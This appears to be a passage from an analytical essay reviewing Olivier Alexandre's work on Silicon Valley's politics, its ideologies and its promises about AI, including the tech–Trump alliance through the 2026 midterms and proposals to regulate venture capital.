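Alexandre says that most of Silicon Valley did not turn to Trump. By his figures, Trump's share of the vote in San Francisco rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 16 per cent in 2024, but did not exceed 25 per cent in the Valley's three counties. The second figure is slightly too low, since Riccardi gives 28 per cent for Trump and 68 for Harris in Santa Clara County, which covers most of the Valley. The county moved eight points towards Trump, the same as California as a whole, so there is no sign in these results of a special shift among tech workers.

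According to Alexandre, employees of Netflix, Google and Apple still gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. But Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump, while Bill Gates, the former head of Microsoft, reportedly gave Harris $50 million. Musk could therefore outspend many people in the industry who disagreed with him, and he also campaigned on X, the social network he owned.

The leaders seldom wanted a smaller state in every respect in return. An interview by Delépine (2025), *Elon Musk et la Tech veulent réduire la sphère publique*, quotes Alexandre in its headline as saying that Musk and tech want to shrink the public sphere to the benefit of the private one. Musk's work cutting federal agencies fits that description. But OSW reports that Apple obtained a tariff exemption for its iPhones and that the chipmaker Nvidia persuaded Trump to let it sell more advanced chips to China. These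 favours from a powerful government to particular companies fit Alexandre's idea of the company as the basic political unit better than they fit libertarianism.

### Did the alliance last?

Alexandre doubted in March 2025 that the alliance would last long. He saw a strong tension between the industry, which depends on immigrants, and workers who had suffered from the loss of factories and wanted closed borders. The first clash came in late 2024, when some of Trump's supporters objected to his choice of Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born engineer, as an AI adviser. Alexandre thought Vice President J. D. Vance, who came from Ohio's middle class and had Thiel's backing, would be crucial to holding the two sides together.

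The alliance lasted longer than his remark suggests. Musk fell out with Trump, and Cafetech's *La Silicon Valley se prosterne devant Donald Trump* notes that he was absent from a meeting where the heads of Meta, Apple, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI smiled for the cameras. But on 8 October 2026 Trump gave medals to Musk, Brin and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Some days earlier, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026), Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to the White House to sign on to the president's "Super Intelligence" agenda.

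Then the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Big technology companies had given Republican campaign groups more than $600 million, according to the Korean journalist 김 (2026), who summarises the *Financial Times* in *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'*. After the defeat, the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser wanted to send the tech moguls back to Silicon Valley. Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, complained that the party had gambled its majority on AI companies' money and ignored its own voters. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) had already described her in June as a prominent conservative opponent of the industry.

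Alexandre was right that Trump's base and his tech allies would clash, but he expected them to clash over immigration and jobs. By late 2026 they were fighting largely over AI. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes the *Washington Post*, which attributed the Democrats' victories partly to anger over data centres and fear of AI. The industry was spending heavily on AI, so it could not easily give way on either issue.

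His description of the outer layer has held up better. People who join a winner for advantage can be expected to leave when he loses. Within days, OpenAI had hired a daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Meta and Palantir, a data company that works for the government, were looking for lobbyists close to the Democrats. *Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026) describes moguls "suddenly changing their tune". They had practical reasons, since the Democrats planned to question tech executives under oath once the new Congress met in January 2027.

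The order of the layers is more doubtful. If they reflected attachment to Trump, the inner circle should have been the last to leave, but Musk had already broken with him once. By 23 November Conzett (2026), in *Musk, Zuckerberg, Karp*, was naming both Musk and Zuckerberg among those turning away. It is still too early to call the alliance over, because Trump remains president until January 2029 and companies that need export licences, tariff exemptions or federal contracts will go on dealing with him.

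## How does he read the promises made for AI?

Alexandre has said little about AI companies, most of it in a few sentences from interviews. He gathered nearly all his material before ChatGPT came out, and his book treats AI as the latest in a line of technologies. Deubel lists these as radio in the 1910s, then transistors, microprocessors, personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, and AI in the 2010s. Alexandre's view of AI therefore has to be inferred largely from what he says about the industry's promises in general.

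### A religion of the future

Alexandre discusses these promises mainly in "Technology, a Religion of the Future", a chapter of 24 pages in the English edition. Abélès calls the outlook it describes "eschatological", a word theologians use for doctrines about the end of history and the fate of humanity. Believers expect new technology, from biotechnology to AI, to lead people to a better life, much as others expect salvation. According to Abélès, Alexandre draws his evidence from what prominent people in tech say and from the institutes and think tanks around Harvard, Berkeley and Stanford. These sources are better evidence of what leaders preach than of what ordinary engineers believe.

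Deubel says the ideologies people most often attribute to tech's billionaires are libertarianism, transhumanism (with its hope of improving body and mind) and longtermism. Talking to CNRS News, Alexandre also named the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable, but he didn't elaborate on it. He said more about longtermists, whom he describes as asking how to preserve human potential over the very long term and trying to anticipate what will happen over hundreds of years so as to "save and optimise" future innovations.

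His description of longtermism is too narrow. Philosophers who defend the view consider protecting humanity's long-run potential a leading moral priority because an enormous number of people may one day live. They care about innovation only so far as it helps or endangers those people, and they think in thousands or millions of years. Many of them regard advanced AI as one of the gravest dangers. The American media scholar Dave Karpf, whose critique Startup Book's *Tech giants* summarises, mentions the fear of hostile AI, although he condemns longtermism as an excuse for ignoring people who suffer now. Alexandre leaves out this fear, which makes longtermism look more like the other promises than it is.

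Alexandre also doubts that these currents form a single doctrine. According to Startup-Book's review *Tech*, he describes them as mixtures of anarchism, liberalism and isolationism, marked by a lack of empathy and a wish to go beyond the limits of mind and body. But he wonders how new or coherent they can be as a whole in a region where most people are pragmatic progressives.

The philosopher Anne Alombert argues in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025) that transhumanist discourse is the Valley's main ideology and serves the interests of Californian industry. Her chief example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who became a director of engineering at Google and expects growing computing power to bring about a superintelligence. She finds the same mythology in the open letter of March 2023 in which Musk and others warned of machine minds that might threaten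 humanity. But one inventor's books and one letter can't show what three million people believe. Alexandre says only that these currents are influential, a more modest and better supported claim. The blogger at Startup Book suspects that those who hold such ideas are a minority, "perhaps tiny" but too visible.

### How the ideas travel

To show how the currents relate, Alexandre uses a map that Julia Galef published on her blog in 2013. Galef is a writer who helped found a centre in Berkeley that teaches rational thinking, so she drew the map as an insider. The map can show which groups influence each other, but not how many people belong to each. It was also ten years old when the French edition came out, and it predates OpenAI, which was founded in 2015.

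*On y voit (presque) rien* (Alexandre, 2025), the slides for a lecture in Avignon that December, sets out a newer list of 21 currents along a timeline from the 1940s to the 2000s. It starts with groups such as libertarians and utopian socialists. Later entries include transhumanists, "singularists", "AI for Good", accelerationists and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has close ties to longtermism. Accelerationists want technology, including AI, to develop faster, while many effective altruists would slow AI down. Such disagreements make it hard to describe these currents as one religion, unless a religion can include opposing beliefs.

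Alexandre lists culture with capital and talent among the usual explanations of Silicon Valley, and labels all three "preconceptions" and "stereotypes". He then proposes to move from "what" to "how", and turns to the local rules of conduct. His slides are terse, but they suggest he cares less about what players believe about the future than about how they behave when they talk about it.

Alexandre told CNRS News that the ideologies spread through online publications and through groups that meet where business, universities and foundations overlap. He gave no example, but DeepMind's early funding is one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI may destroy humanity, gathered a following known as the rationalists. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, he introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company, to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. Alexandre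 had to learn the same practice of introduction through a mutual acquaintance during his fieldwork, though this introduction connected people interested in superintelligence.

The example also shows that people can take up an idea and reject its conclusion. Yudkowsky fears artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work, but in 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it.

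### Stories that bring in money and staff

Nine in ten projects in Silicon Valley fail, and nobody can prove in advance that theirs will succeed, so people tell stories about it. Alexandre told CNRS News that a story gives a company or a person some control over an uncertain situation. Telling it is a way to manage one's image, to sell, and to submit to other people's evaluation. He learned to be suspicious of such stories and says nobody should take them at face value. In his 2025 slides, Alexandre quotes a guide to local manners that Romain Serman published on a blog in 2016. Serman advises connecting one's point to "something bigger", such as a mission or a journey, and compares a good story to a missile with a precise target. He also says that nothing is more objective than data, so a newcomer has to be good with both stories and data.

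The high rate of failure encourages founders to promise a lot. If an investor puts equal sums into ten companies and nine fail, the tenth has to return ten times what was put into it for the investor to break even. The Startup Book blogger, who advises founders, estimates that investors look for about 1,000 times their money before the seed stage, 100 times at the seed stage, ten times in the next rounds and two or three times in the late ones. A founder who has only a plan and a modest improvement to offer has little chance with such investors. Alexandre's slides contrast "normal" capitalism, whose list of features ends with profits, with digital capitalism, whose list ends with promises.

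Companies also need stories to attract staff. Abélès reports that they offer developers a "vision" and "values" on top of high pay. Developers who leave to found a company need even more persuading. In a passage that Startup-Book's *Tech* reproduces, Alexandre points out that they give up a high salary, bonuses and health insurance for more work and a low chance of success, which is strange in a profession attached to logic. The developers cite the local entrepreneurial culture and a wish to keep control of the value they create. Believing that the project will change the world would also make the sacrifice easier.

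This account of storytelling is convincing, but the 90/10 ratio describes companies and projects. It gives us good reason to doubt a founder who says their company will win, but little reason to doubt that the technology will arrive. If ten companies promise the same invention and nine go bankrupt, the promise still comes true if the tenth succeeds. Yahoo!, for example, faded while searching the web became part of daily life.

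The wish to sell AI doesn't easily explain the warnings either. The open letter that Alombert cites, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", called for a halt in development, which would be an unusual way to advertise a product. Musk may have had a commercial motive for signing, since he started his own AI company that same year and could have gained from a rival's delay. But many others signed too, and anyone who explains the letter this way would need to find a motive for each of them.

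### Altman's trillions and the workers in Nairobi

Alexandre speaks most directly about AI in his September 2025 interview with University of California Press. He asks which other worlds the Silicon Valley model keeps us from exploring. With Altman seeking trillions of dollars for his company and Musk saying that Mars should be our absolute priority, Alexandre wonders how far their visions and business ambitions "reduce the scope of our future". He says that treating Silicon Valley as the only model gives its entrepreneurs "a monopoly on our futures".

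This argument holds even if Altman is right and OpenAI builds everything it promises. The money, engineers and electricity would still have been unavailable for anything else, and the public would have had no part in the choice. For scale, a trillion dollars is more than fourteen times the $69 billion of venture capital that Alexandre's slides cite for Silicon Valley, from a 2025 index.

"Monopoly" is too strong a word, however. Altman and Musk are rivals with different plans, and Alexandre himself, in his review of Broca, criticises Broca for treating "big tech" as a single bloc. He recalls there that Kodak, Nokia and BlackBerry also once looked secure. A weaker version of his point still holds, because even when entrepreneurs compete, the public can choose only among the futures they have proposed.

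Alexandre doesn't analyse what AI companies promise, but one of Altman's statements closely fits Alexandre's argument. In *Derrière l’intelligence artificielle, le retour d’utopies technologiques*, the journalist Piquard (2023) reported that Altman said in May 2023 that people had lost their optimism about the future. Altman thought everyone had a duty to revive it, and the only way he knew was to use technology "to create abundance". Alexandre accepts the idea of abundance for information but not for natural resources.

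A defender of Altman could answer that better knowledge makes resources go further. A new material may replace a scarce metal, and a better forecast may save a harvest. Alexandre doesn't consider this reply. His argument would be stronger if he asked whether AI companies work on such problems and whether the savings exceed the energy and water their data centres use.

His other remark about an AI company concerns labour. In 2023 he told CNRS News that Nairobi had become an important outsourcing platform for Silicon Valley companies such as OpenAI, but he didn't say how many people worked there for OpenAI or on what terms. In the same interview he criticised companies for sending content moderation to countries with much lower social and environmental standards than the West. People in those countries may already be suffering harm from developments that others expect to benefit from.

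### Which promises can anyone check?

People who profit from a promise have a reason to make it whether or not it is true, so their motive doesn't show whether it is. Alexandre is therefore consistent in declining to say whether Altman or Musk is right. But his readers then need another way to judge the promises, such as asking what would count as keeping them.

Alexandre recounts a bet that shows how hard such promises are to test. In 1995 Kirkpatrick Sale, an American left-wing writer who had smashed an IBM computer with a sledgehammer, bet Kevin Kelly of *Wired* $1,000 that the computer industry would bring about a general collapse by 2020. Sale expected an economic crisis worse than that of 1929, a revolt of the poor against the rich and a series of natural disasters. Alexandre says that their editor declared a draw, but the *Wired* article he cites, by Steven Levy, reported a narrow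 win for Kelly. Even a clear win would have shown only that society had not collapsed, because the bet did not cover Kelly's promise that computers would end economic crises and the dominance of large companies.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, on mostly software tasks. The best model it had tested by then reached about an hour, and later models have gone well beyond that.

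The product manager in Alexandre's 2020 slides expected an AI to sort software bugs within five years, a forecast that now looks cautious. The manager also claimed that the change was inevitable. METR's figures can't support that claim, because whether a company gets rid of its testers also depends on its managers, the law and how the testers respond.

Critics of the industry make forecasts too. Alombert argues that language models eliminate novelty, in science as elsewhere, because they calculate the most probable text from past texts. But in December 2023, more than a year before her essay, Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes short programs, a second program scores them, and the model then tries to improve on the best. FunSearch found a cap set, a collection of points with no three on a line, that was larger than any mathematicians had known in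 eight dimensions, so Alombert was wrong about novelty. Her other argument, that a few companies control these systems and use them for their own ends, doesn't depend on what the models can do.

Neither result does much to prove that AI will bring the abundance Altman promises. When a model does a programmer's work, the gain may go to the company's shareholders, to its customers or to the programmer, and METR doesn't measure which. Alexandre's scepticism is strongest on this point, because something similar happened with the internet. Its promoters correctly predicted that it would spread everywhere, but they also expected it to weaken large companies, which, he writes, have never concentrated so much wealth. Still, one precedent can't establish what will happen with AI. Some benefits, such as a new drug, may follow more directly from AI's capabilities than the end of monopolies could have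 followed from the internet.

### Control of venture capital

Alexandre told University of California Press that "the future is political", and asked whether we want a democratic way to choose it. In the book, according to Abélès, he addresses "political and business leaders" and calls in particular for supervising and controlling venture capital. Deubel's summary ends with a broader demand for regulation to enforce ethical principles and direct companies' investment towards sustainable development.

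Regulating venture capital is a sensible start, since investors decide early which projects get a chance. But it may have too little effect on AI. If one company wants trillions and the whole region's venture capital totals $69 billion, most of the money must come from elsewhere, such as large companies, lenders and foreign states. A law on venture capital would therefore affect new companies more than the ones Alexandre worries about.

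Democratic choice also takes time. At the doubling rate METR reported in 2025, the tasks that AI can complete would become about eleven times longer in the two years between elections to Congress, so voters would be judging very different systems from those that existed when they last voted. A legislature could set conditions in advance, such as requiring a company to pass certain tests before it releases a more capable model, but Alexandre doesn't go into such details.

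Abélès complains about this lack of detail. He writes that the call to politicise tech deserves a more rigorous discussion, and that the book itself leaves the impression that the industry will resist state control for a long time. Alexandre's later remarks support Abélès. Biden's plan for social and environmental standards in venture capital was close to what Alexandre recommends, and Alexandre says in the interview that Astrid reproduces that it helped drive some investors to Trump.

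Alexandre probably wouldn't conclude that control is hopeless, since he faults Broca for fatalism and insists that large companies' power depends on institutions that keep changing. This is a fair reason to keep trying, but legislators would still have to work out what to try next.

Abélès also thinks Alexandre should have examined the ideology, and transhumanism above all, more thoroughly. This gap makes it harder to predict what the remedy, control of venture capital, would change. Investors who fund AI for profit will respond to taxes and standards, because these affect their profits. Others may believe that they are saving humanity or building its successor, and they might accept heavy losses to continue. Alexandre doesn't say how many investors of each sort there are.
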